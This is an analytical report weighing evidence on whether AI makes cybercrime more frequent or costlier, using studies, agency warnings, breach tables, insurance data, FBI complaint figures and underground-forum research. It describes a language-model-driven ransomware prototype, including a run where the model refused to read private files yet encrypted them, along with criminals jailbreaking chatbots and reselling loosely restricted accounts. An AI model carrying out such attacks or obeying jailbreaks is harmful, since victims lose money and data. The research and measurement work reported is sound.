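Other tests varied widely in cost. A model searched a million public images for sensitive financial information at about one cent each, which yielded 12 real finds at more than $800 per find. Searching 680 recordings of Enron's business calls cost at most $15 and turned up three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, though Enron is an unusually good place to look for business crime. In another test, a model operated a bank's website well enough to send $500 to a chosen recipient, for about $3 in fees. In practice, the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays someone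 new, which would have stopped a real theft.

### Attacks on little-used software

The other half of the argument is that criminals concentrate on popular software, because studying a program with a thousand users takes about as much effort as studying one with a million. Programs with few users are often badly protected, but like Herley's ordinary internet users, they escape attack because they aren't worth a criminal's time.

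Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported problems in 54, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three that were serious. The model's fees came to $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. A criminal would have to make more than nine cents from every user of a flawed extension just to cover those fees, and would also have to pay for the checking and for building an attack, which the model couldn't do. Carlini and colleagues concluded that this was still too expensive. For comparison, they cite an average reward of $501 for reporting one common type of flaw to companies with millions of users.

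Those limits applied to the models of early 2025. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The expectation that AI would help the most skilled groups little is therefore out of date, although AI's effect on how much money they make is unknown.

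Developers use the same ability to repair their software. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. When the article appeared on 3 November, British officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of flaws people were finding.

Half of the prediction came true within three months of the paper, when Anthropic reported a criminal whose agent tailored each ransom to the victim. There is much less evidence for the other half. The AI-assisted break-ins the NCSC has described exploit familiar mistakes, such as forgotten keys, and don't seem to involve new flaws in obscure programs.

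### A ransomware prototype that costs 70 cents to run

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about small victims. The researchers, at New York University, built ransomware that carries instructions in ordinary English for a language model. Once on a machine, it uses the model to explore the system, pick out the sensitive files, decide what to do with them and write the ransom note. The researchers tested it with two open models in isolated environments simulating a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller.

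The models nearly always chose the action the researchers thought right for the machine, which was to steal files from the personal computer, encrypt those on the company server and destroy those on the controller. They recognised most of the sensitive files on the computer and the server, but only 63% to 69% on the controller. Every run produced a usable ransom note. Raz and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $0.70 if a criminal paid for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time. (At its list price, the 23,000 tokens they report would have cost at most 23 cents, but either amount is trivial.)

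From this they conclude that automation removes the need for skilled staff and makes it worthwhile to extort smaller victims "once deemed unprofitable". The direction of this effect is plausible and agrees with Herley's reasoning. But the 70 cents covers only part of the crime. The prototype starts on a machine that someone has already broken into, doesn't spread through the network, and leaves out negotiation and payment.

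Suppose access to a small firm costs a criminal $500 and one firm in four pays. To break even, the criminal must get $2,000 from each paying firm for the access and another $2.80 for the AI. Making the AI free would hardly change this total. An agent that also made access cheaper could reduce it much more, and gaining access is the part of the work that ARTEX and similar programs automate.

Raz and colleagues also say that personalised ransom notes make victims more likely to pay, but they didn't test this on anyone. Guardrails might prevent the personalisation without preventing the crime. In one run, the larger model refused to read out the contents of private files, so the ransom note was generic, but it then encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files anyway.

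Badly written ransomware can change how much a victim loses without helping the criminal. In seven of the eight runs where the smaller model encrypted the files, its code did not follow the standard method. The criminal could usually allow for the mistake. In rare cases, it could make the encryption weak enough to break, which saves the victim money, or make the files unrecoverable even if the victim pays. If many unskilled people start using such tools, some losses will be larger because the software failed.

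### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about attackers who use AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, but the agency gave no count, so the size of the rise is unclear. It attributed the rise to programs such as ARTEX, which had become widely available and which attackers could run cheaply on open models or on illegally resold access.

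Most of what the NCSC said suggests more incidents rather than worse ones. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people. In its annual review, the agency likewise expects AI to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of attackers without changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). But a year earlier it had forecast that attacks would also become more intense.

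AI agents might still make individual break-ins more severe, because an agent that searches without tiring could find customer records that a hurried intruder would miss. But the NCSC says the agents are noisy and easy to detect, and a victim who notices early usually loses less. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later. The harm from a foothold depends on what the intruder does next, so some of the harm from these incidents may not have happened yet.

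The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (The Trump administration has told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The bureau said attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It didn't say which American agencies they had targeted and announced no arrests, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, another federal body, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The warning is good evidence that such attacks are widespread, but there is no earlier figure to compare "numerous" with, and it doesn't report what the attacks cost.

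### Japan's breach reports

Businesses in Japan must report serious leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission received 830 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with 303 in all of September. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the previous fiscal year.

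The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short paper on recent trends, also groups the reports by how many people each leak affected, so readers can check whether leaks became larger as well as more frequent.

| People affected | Reports, April to September | Reports, 1–16 October | Increase in reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 1,093 | 588 | 6.2 times |
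| 100,000 to 1 million | 39 | 23 | 6.7 times |
| More than 1 million | 19 | 22 | 13 times |
| Unknown | 113 | 197 | 20 times |
| All | 1,264 | 830 | 7.5 times |

Most of the October reports concern leaks that affected at most 100,000 people, so the surge is mainly in number. But the largest leaks increased about twice as fast as the small ones. Among reports where the number of people affected is known, the share with more than a million rose from 1.7% to 3.5%. Even if none of the unknown cases were that large, the share rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

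This could mean that the attackers got more out of each break-in or went after larger companies, but some leaks may also have been counted more than once. When someone breaks into a contractor that holds a company's customer data, both the contractor and the company may report it. A break-in at a contractor with 40 clients could therefore produce 41 reports, and if the clients are large, many of those reports will be of large leaks. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that break-ins through contractors have become more common. If the largest leaks had increased only as fast as the small ones, the regulator would have received about ten reports of them in October instead of 22. A few break-ins at contractors could account for the difference.

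Reports can also increase faster than break-ins. After weeks of news about attacks, companies check their systems and may discover intrusions from months earlier. The regulator counts a leak in the month it receives the first report, regardless of when the break-in happened. But extra checking alone is unlikely to explain a rise of this size, especially as Britain and the United States described more attacks over the same period.

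The role of AI is less certain. *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the Japanese attacks were carried out with AI tools, but the regulator's table doesn't separate AI-assisted attacks from others. The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but it would also fit a newly popular method that didn't need AI.

The table doesn't measure money either. The number of people affected by leaks since April adds up to about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people are counted more than once. Someone probably loses less the third time their address leaks than the first time. A leak of 5,000 medical records can also do more harm than a leak of five million email addresses.

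### Insurance claims and ransom payments

Insurers routinely measure the number of claims per policy, which they call "frequency", separately from the average loss per claim, which they call "severity". These figures correspond closely to two parts of the loss formula.

Coalition's 2025 claims report, which covers 2024, shows no general increase in severity. Coalition's clients made 3% fewer ransomware claims than in 2023, and the average loss from ransomware fell by 7%, to $292,000. The average loss from business email compromise rose by 23%, to $35,000. Better impersonation might have contributed to that rise, but higher legal bills or a different mix of clients might have too.

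Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, although the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about half. The amount paid per claimed victim therefore fell by almost 40%, but the median payment more than quadrupled, to nearly $60,000.

Both can be true if fewer victims pay and those who stop paying are mostly the ones who faced small demands. The median payment then rises even if no gang raises its demands. This is the same change in victim mix as in the earlier table of invented crimes, but in the opposite direction. Neither the median nor the total includes what victims spent on recovery.

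The figures also vary too much from quarter to quarter to reveal a modest effect of AI. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists for their victims, put the average payment at $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $377,000 in the third. When losses are heavy-tailed, a few very large payments can explain most of such a swing. Both averages are well below the $2 million that Raz and colleagues cite from a security company's blog as the typical payout by 2025.

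Even if the figures stayed steady, we couldn't isolate AI's effect, because many other things affect them. Police shut down gangs, more companies keep backups that let them refuse to pay, and insurers turn away applicants with poor security. If AI made attacks 20% more frequent while better precautions stopped a sixth of them, claims would stay level (1.2 × 5/6 = 1).

Insurance data is also likely to miss the victims that Carlini et al. and Raz et al. expect AI to add. Many small firms have no cyber insurance, and a firm with a $25,000 deductible has little reason to claim for a $10,000 ransom. A wave of small extortions could have almost no effect on claims, and the average claim would remain high. Payment tracing can pick up payments of any size, but it depends on knowing which addresses belong to criminals, and a newcomer working alone with an agent is less likely to have a known address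 than an established gang.

Claims from autumn 2026 will mostly appear in reports published in 2027. To isolate the effect of AI, insurers would have to record whether each intruder used an agent and then compare victims of similar size with similar protection. They may be able to identify agents in some attacks, since programs like ARTEX leave recognisable traces. It will be much harder to tell whether a criminal asked a chatbot how much to demand.

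## What complaint statistics and victim surveys show

Insurance claims mostly come from organisations that can afford cover. Complaints to the police and surveys of victims also include households and small losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) keeps one of the main American collections of complaints. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, is the first to count complaints that mention AI. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

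### How a complaint gets the AI tag

The FBI applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has shown that the criminal used AI. The tag therefore covers complaints from a company that paid a deepfake of its chief executive, someone who merely suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages, and someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. Complaints of the last kind may be common. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that deceptive claims about AI products have become more common, and it has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI could make for customers.

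Complaint counts also include attempts that cost the target nothing. According to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, 256,256 of 859,532 complaints (30%) involved an actual loss. More than 59,000 complaints were about fake road-toll demands, with combined losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reported that the average victim lost $19,372, but that is the average over all complaints, including those without a loss. Complaints with a loss averaged about $65,000.

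The average loss per complaint depends on both how much victims lose and what share of complaints involve a loss. AI-tagged complaints average about $39,900. If everyone who lost money lost $65,000, whether or not AI was involved, the AI-tagged average would be about $39,900 with 61% of those complaints involving a loss.

### The choice of comparison group

The average loss in AI-tagged complaints appears to be almost the same as in "cyber-enabled fraud" generally, for which the FBI reports 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion in losses in 2025, an average of $39,100. The AI-tagged average is nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints, but those million complaints include a great many phishing reports with no loss.

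The second comparison is misleading too, because not all AI-tagged complaints are about fraud. Cyber-enabled fraud covers 16 of the FBI's 26 crime types, including investment fraud, business email compromise and extortion, and the counts for those 16 add up exactly to the FBI's total for cyber-enabled fraud. Only 9,983 AI-tagged complaints fall under the same 16 types, with an average loss of $75,100. The rest are about other crimes, such as phishing and harassment, or are missing from the FBI's breakdown by type, which omits about 40% of AI-tagged complaints without explanation.

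AI-tagged fraud is therefore nearly twice as costly as cyber-enabled fraud in general. Much of that gap comes from the mix of fraud types. Investment fraud, one of the costliest types, makes up 44% of AI-tagged fraud complaints but only 16% of all cyber-enabled fraud. If every AI-tagged fraud complaint had cost the average for its type, the AI-tagged average would have been $62,100. The actual average is 21% higher.

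| AI-tagged group | Mean loss | Comparison group | Mean loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-tagged complaints | $39,900 | All complaints | $20,700 | 1.9 |
| All AI-tagged complaints | $39,900 | Cyber-enabled fraud | $39,100 | 1.0 |
| AI-tagged fraud | $75,100 | Cyber-enabled fraud | $39,100 | 1.9 |
| AI-tagged fraud | $75,100 | The same mix of frauds at their usual averages | $62,100 | 1.2 |

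The last comparison is the fairest, and it leaves a modest difference for AI to explain.

### Losses within each type of crime

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%. The table compares AI-tagged complaints with all complaints of the same type.

| | AI-tagged complaints | Mean loss, AI-tagged | Mean loss, all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 | 1.2 |
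| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 | 1.8 |
| Technical support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 | 0.8 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 | 0.8 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $15,600 | $19,500 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 | 1.2 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 | 1.1 |
| Phishing | 803 | $12,800 | $1,100 | 11.4 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 | 1.2 |

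AI-tagged losses are higher for six of these nine crime types and lower for three, whereas they should be higher for nearly every type if AI generally made victims lose more. One of the three is romance fraud, where a chatbot's long conversations might be expected to help offenders most. However, the FBI's romance category also includes calls from a supposed relative in distress, which bring in far less than false courtships. The 357 complaints about such calls in 2024 reported an average loss of about $7,600. If cloned voices make these calls a larger share of AI-tagged romance complaints, they would lower that group's average loss.

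The two largest ratios are the least reliable. In business email compromise, a single loss of about $14 million could account for the whole difference, and the alleged New York ring of fake executives took up to $11.6 million from one victim. The phishing ratio probably reflects who mentions AI more than any effect of AI on losses. Most people who report a phishing message have lost nothing and have little reason to speculate about how the sender wrote it, while someone who has lost money is likely to give a fuller account.

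There are enough investment fraud complaints for the difference to be worth explaining. Cryptocurrency isn't the reason, because investment complaints average about $118,000 with cryptocurrency and $120,000 without it. Age could be part of it, since investment victims aged 60 or over lose more than twice as much as younger ones. People who lose a lot of money are also more likely to investigate what happened, and so to come across the idea that AI was involved. In that case, a large loss would make the AI tag more likely, and AI need not have increased the loss.

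### People over 60

People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 AI-tagged complaints with losses of $352 million, an average of about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $38,500 across all complaints from this age group. They filed 14% of the AI-tagged complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

Investment fraud seems the likely explanation for the high average loss, but the FBI doesn't break these 3,143 complaints down by type. Based on its other tables, investment complaints from this age group average about $208,000 and all others about $23,000. At those averages, investment fraud would have to make up 48% of the AI-tagged complaints to produce their $112,000 average, compared with 8% of all complaints from older people.

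Older people file 23% of all investment complaints. If they also filed 23% of the AI-tagged ones, those would number about 1,010, or 32% of the 3,143, and the average loss would be about $82,000. Investment fraud would then account for about 60% of the gap between $38,500 and $112,000.

The other $30,000 per complaint could come from AI, from a few very large losses, or from older people filing more than their usual share of AI-tagged investment complaints. If older people filed 35% of those complaints, that would explain the entire gap. It would also explain about half of the difference between AI-tagged and other investment fraud in the previous table, because older investors have more money to lose.

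### Growth from 2024 to 2025

Total losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter in 2025. The number of complaints rose 17% and the average loss rose 7%, from $19,372 to $20,699, so roughly 70% of the growth came from the increase in complaints.

Almost all the growth in fraud losses came from an increase in complaints. The FBI added identity theft and charity fraud to its cyber-enabled fraud category in 2025, so the published totals for the two years aren't comparable. Without those two types, complaints rose 26% and the average loss rose less than 2%.

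| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Complaints | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | +17% | +7% |
| Cyber-enabled fraud, same crime types | +26% | +2% |
| Investment | +52% | −14% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | −5% |
| Technical support | +33% | +10% |
| Romance and confidence | +29% | +7% |
| Government impersonation | +87% | +5% |

A convincing imitation of the boss should raise losses most in business email compromise. Total losses from this crime rose from $2.8 billion in 2024 to $3.0 billion in 2025, but the average loss per complaint fell from $137,000 in 2023 to $129,000 in 2024 and $123,000 in 2025. Losses in the ordinary case may be shrinking slightly even if they are growing in famous deepfake cases.

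The average investment loss fell from $137,000 in 2024 to $118,500 in 2025, as we would expect if AI let gangs spend time on less wealthy people. But the average was $115,500 in 2023, so the 2024 figure may have been unusually high. The FBI estimates that it saved 3,780 people $226 million in 2025 by warning them that they were caught in a cryptocurrency investment scam. Even if all of them filed complaints, those savings would explain only about a sixth of the fall.

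The data do not show that AI caused any of these changes. The FBI did not tag AI-related complaints in earlier years, so nobody can tell whether they grew faster than others. The tagged complaints are also too few to account for most of the increase. Even if all 22,364 had been new in 2025, they would have made up 15% of the additional complaints and 21% of the additional losses. AI could have contributed to many untagged crimes, but larger scam compounds, more leaked personal data, and greater willingness to complain could also explain the increase.

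The pattern of growth is also unstable. From 2023 to 2024, complaints fell about 2% while losses rose 33%, so the average loss per complaint rose about 36%. The average rose partly because people reported fewer failed attempts, though Axios took the rise in losses as a sign that scammers were getting better at tricking people. Phishing complaints, which involve very little money, fell from 299,000 to 193,000. Among all other complaints, the number rose about 15% and the average loss about 16%.

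### Figures from the FTC and British banks

The FTC combines its own fraud reports with reports from other bodies, including the FBI, so the two agencies' figures overlap. In 2024 the number of reports was stable but losses rose 25%. The FTC explained that 38% of the people who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27% a year earlier. If the number of people who lost money rose by about 41% and total losses by only 25%, the average loss per person fell by about 11%. Total losses rose because a higher proportion of reports involved a loss, though the headline figure could again be mistaken for a rise in individual losses.

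In 2025 reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million and losses from about $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion, so the average loss per report rose by about 10%. Part of the increase in reports may come from broader data collection, since the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) says the agency added 70 data sources that year.

The FTC says the growth in losses since 2020 came largely from a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. That could mean individual frauds have become more severe, or that the kinds of fraud that take such large sums have become more common. The second explanation fits the FBI's figures on investment fraud for 2025, when complaints rose by half and the average loss fell. Investment scams accounted for about half of the total losses reported to the FTC.

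People filed about a million reports of imposter scams in 2025 and lost $3.5 billion. About four in five reported no loss, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). The average among the rest was about $17,500, 25 times the median. If AI added thousands of victims who each lost a few hundred dollars, the median would hardly move and the average would fall. These figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

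In Britain, the trade body UK Finance counts fraud cases from banks' own records. In 2024, the average loss per case fell for one kind of fraud and rose for another. Cases in which criminals used someone's card or account without permission rose 14% to about 3.1 million, but losses rose only 2% to £722 million, so the average fell by about a tenth to £230. Cases in which criminals tricked people into making a payment themselves fell 20% to about 186,000, but losses fell only 2% to £451 million, so the average rose by more than a fifth to about £2,400.

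Deepfakes and chatbots should matter most in the second kind, where the average loss rose. But the number of cases fell, which is hard to reconcile with AI making such scams much easier to run. Banks also had a growing incentive to stop these payments, because British rules from October 2024 required them to reimburse most victims. If their checks stopped many small purchase scams, the average loss in the remaining cases would have risen even if criminals hadn't changed their methods.

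### Whether victims know that AI was involved

Surveys can reach people who never complain to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, of whom 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Of those scams, 12% reportedly involved AI or a deepfake. Given the sample size, the true share of victims who would say so is probably between 9% and 15%.

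Gallup's figure is well above the FBI's 2.2%. Gallup asked every victim about AI, whereas the FBI tags a complaint only if the person happens to mention it. Neither figure measures how many scammers used AI. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. A person may notice a strange voice or a face that moves oddly, but a message polished by a chatbot contains no obvious sign of it. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT every day, yet only 6% of investment complaints to the FBI mention AI.

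The FBI draws a similar conclusion from the small share of investment losses with an AI tag, saying that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is plausible, but the share would be just as small if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

Unrecognised AI makes it harder to measure severity, because the comparison group contains AI crimes too. Investment complaints tagged as involving AI have average losses of $145,100, which is 24% more than the average of about $116,800 for untagged ones. If half of the untagged complaints also involved AI and had the same average loss as the tagged ones, the other half would average only about $88,500, and the real difference would be 64%. The 24% figure could also be too high, if people mention AI because they lost a lot or because the scam pretended to sell it.

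Gallup didn't publish separate losses for the scams with AI, and about 57 cases would be too few for a reliable average. Even the mean loss for all scams, $5,578, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about $2,500 to $10,100. The median was $500. Gallup estimates the national total at $68 billion, with an interval from $33 billion to $114 billion. Each respondent stands for about 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $500,000 would add about $26 billion to the total, a problem that Florêncio and Herley described in 2011.

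The survey gives a rough idea of how rarely scam attempts succeed. About 41% of adults said they encountered a scam attempt at least once a day, which amounts to at least 40 billion attempts a year. An estimated 15 million adults lost money, or about one for every 2,600 attempts. If AI raised that to one in 1,300, twice as many people would lose money even if scammers contacted people no more often. A single survey can't show whether this is happening, but repeating it each year could.

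### Which losses go unreported

Most victims do not report to the agencies that publish these statistics. In the Gallup survey, 55% told a bank, but only 13% told the FTC or federal law enforcement. For federal law enforcement alone, Gallup's figure was 7%, while a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found 15%, according to ASIS International.

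Victims report large losses more often than small ones, so federal complaint data overstates the typical loss. In the survey, victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about 3% of scams that cost less than $125, 11% of those that cost between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Scams that cost $2,000 or more make up about a quarter of all scams in the survey, but at these rates they make up about 44% of the reported ones. Only 59 respondents had reported to a federal agency, so the exact rates are uncertain.

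Estimates that correct for underreporting vary widely. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. The FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, nearly three times Gallup's central estimate for 2025.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. The group's figure for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The AI estimate therefore assumes that victims report AI-tagged crimes as often as any others, and it adds no new information about AI. The group says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the FBI had already counted the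 AI-tagged losses under investment fraud and other crimes, so adding them would count them twice.

Victims report small losses less often than large ones, so totals of reported losses are also much more sensitive to a few large crimes than to many small ones. If AI led to a million additional frauds of $100 each, victims would lose $100 million, but at Gallup's rates federal agencies would hear about only $3 million of it, in 30,000 reports. If AI instead led to 1,000 additional frauds of $100,000 each, victims would lose the same amount, but the agencies would hear about $20 million of it, in 200 reports.

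## What criminals say about AI on underground forums

Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, but some criminals discuss their use of it on underground forums, websites where people trade stolen data and criminal services, ask for advice and pass the time. Forum posts show which crimes people try to speed up with AI, whether they think it works and where they still get stuck, though they rarely reveal what victims lost.

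### A market in ready-made crime

In the 1980s, hackers were few and fairly skilled, and they built their own tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how that changed. Skilled people began selling their tools, then charged buyers for help using them, and eventually found it more profitable to run the tools as a service. A criminal can now rent a network of infected computers, buy access to a company someone else broke into, download a template for a fake website and pay a specialist to launder the proceeds. Most cybercrime relies on material other people made, and workers with almost no technical skill can run some of it.

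Writing code was therefore seldom the hardest part of the job when chatbots arrived. A chatbot that writes malware competes with scripts that already circulate on the forums, some of them free because they have become less effective. Keeping servers running, dealing with customers, avoiding bans and getting the money out are often harder. Making code easier to produce increases the number of attempts only where a shortage of code was limiting them.

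### Two scenarios for AI-assisted crime

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways AI might change this market. They call the more dramatic one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a Japanese animated series. In this scenario, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, and developers sell it as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can run. Buyers would then compete for the same infected machines and customers.

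The milder scenario is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and lets AI write it. Skilled criminals would get more done, and beginners would flood the market with fragile products they didn't understand, but criminal businesses would make money much as before.

Both scenarios mainly imply more crimes. A gang in a box could make far more attempts, and vibercrime would increase the number of people making them. Neither scenario gives a general reason to expect each victim of the same kind of crime to lose more.

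### What the researchers read

The data come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept threads started after October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

The researchers read 3,203 of these discussions closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that software had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random sample was essential because the model's selection made AI coding look much more common than it was and missed more widespread uses altogether.

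Far fewer than 97,895 threads are about AI, because the search words included "model" and one matching post brought in a whole thread. The software found 122 topics. Eleven concerned AI, and these never contained more than 100 threads a month. That count is too low, because the software failed to assign a topic to 44% of the threads in a set of boards devoted to AI.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 closely. Unless the centre had also begun collecting from more places, AI-related words appeared in about four times as many new threads per month as before.

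### Many small schemes

Forum members mostly used AI in schemes that make small amounts of money repeatedly. Some filled websites with AI-written articles to attract search traffic and sell advertising. Others generated e-books or ran social media bots, often earning no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Promoters of dubious cryptocurrencies used AI to make logos and marketing copy. Even these schemes took a lot of manual work, such as editing the text to sound human and posting it slowly enough to avoid the platforms' filters.

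The use of AI also spread in romance scams and in the related trade of selling sexual chats and pictures while posing as someone else. Sellers used it to answer more customers at once, make convincing images and voice messages for a few of them, and get past identity checks when opening accounts. In early 2025, one seller described answering messages in a cloned voice, which he said made people trust him, and occasionally making live deepfake video calls.

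The forums contain little first-hand information about the crimes with the largest losses. When members discussed deepfake fraud against companies, they were mostly commenting on news stories, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit it. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover new software flaws. Before 2026, they saw almost no discussion of AI agents that run a criminal business, and even in 2026 people mainly used agents for dull maintenance and for bots.

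### Why beginners gained little

Experienced programmers on the forums said AI saved them time. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask the chatbot to fix. Ben Collier, one of the researchers, said in a talk that most members lacked the basic skills to use AI effectively for crime, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*.

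In 2026, coding with Claude became common on the forums, as it did in the software industry, but beginners kept complaining. In a typical thread, a member announced a finished project and then said it made no money. Some members were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Producing the software had evidently not been their main obstacle to making money.

Hughes and colleagues became less dismissive of AI's effects as they added data. In an earlier abstract of *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, they suggested that even complaints about the rise of the "vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption. In the version that covers 2026, they drop this remark and say that AI coding is now widespread, though only skilled people use it effectively.

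Anthropic's data on banned accounts, by contrast, showed more people of low and medium skill using Claude in live operations. Both findings could be true, because Anthropic examined people who had done enough to get banned, while the forums also include people who tried AI and gave up.

### "Dark AI" products

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT as having no guardrails, and have sometimes claimed they were trained for crime. The press and security companies covered these "dark AI" products widely, but forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the products might do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn to hack or build working tools.

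People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They said anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its guardrails.

The same seems to be true in less open communities. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025, drawn from a collection that includes invitation-only sites. Hughes and colleagues describe the findings as close to their own, with many attempts to misuse mainstream models and very little success with custom-made ones. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many of the products in the research just passed requests to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak. These products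 tended to disappear quickly, and buyers argued about their quality and worried that sellers were recording their customers. In a 2023 study, Lin and colleagues found that 212 such services relied on only eight underlying ones.

These products disappointed people who expected a new kind of hacking tool. They might still be good enough for fraud, since a resold mainstream model can write a convincing phishing email.

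### Evidence that guardrails slow criminals down

Forum members found mainstream models easier to jailbreak at first, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open models, which they could run on their own computers. A jailbreak for an open model keeps working because nobody updates the model. But these models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

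ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* gives a similar account from mid-2026. The security company found criminals moving to models with fewer restrictions, even when those models performed worse. It also found people selling accounts that are meant for verified security professionals and have looser restrictions. One seller raised the price from $140 to as much as $600, citing high demand, and a forum member claimed to have paid $500. ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts were genuine.

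A price of $600 would deter some criminals much more than others. It is three weeks' income for someone who makes $200 a week from e-books, but only about 1% of the median ransom payment in 2025. If these prices are typical, guardrails should reduce the number of small crimes more than they limit the size of large ones.

Guardrails also seem to have made it harder to produce fake nude images of real people. In 2023, a forum member charged $1 per picture, or $75 for 90. Customers had little reason to pay if they could easily make the pictures themselves. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, could make them with no special skill, and the resulting abuse led to calls for a ban on the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices people charge for making such images to measure how well guardrails work.

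Complaints are biased evidence, however, because someone whose jailbreak still works has no reason to complain and good reason to keep it secret, since the developer might block it. Guardrails also do little about ordinary programming. Collier pointed out that most of the coding in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small start-up needs, so many criminals can use Claude without a jailbreak.

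### When too many people automate the same scheme

Hughes and colleagues found signs of the saturation Herley described, in which so many criminals automate the same attack that each earns less. Website operators on the forums complained that their income was falling, partly because search engines now answer questions with AI summaries and send them fewer visitors. Many responded by generating even more pages, which increased the competition.

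Romance scammers and sellers of sexual chats described similar pressure. Some thought potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead, and that people had become suspicious of anything that seemed automated. One forum member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. Hughes and colleagues saw others moving to fewer, more personal interactions that brought in more money from each person.

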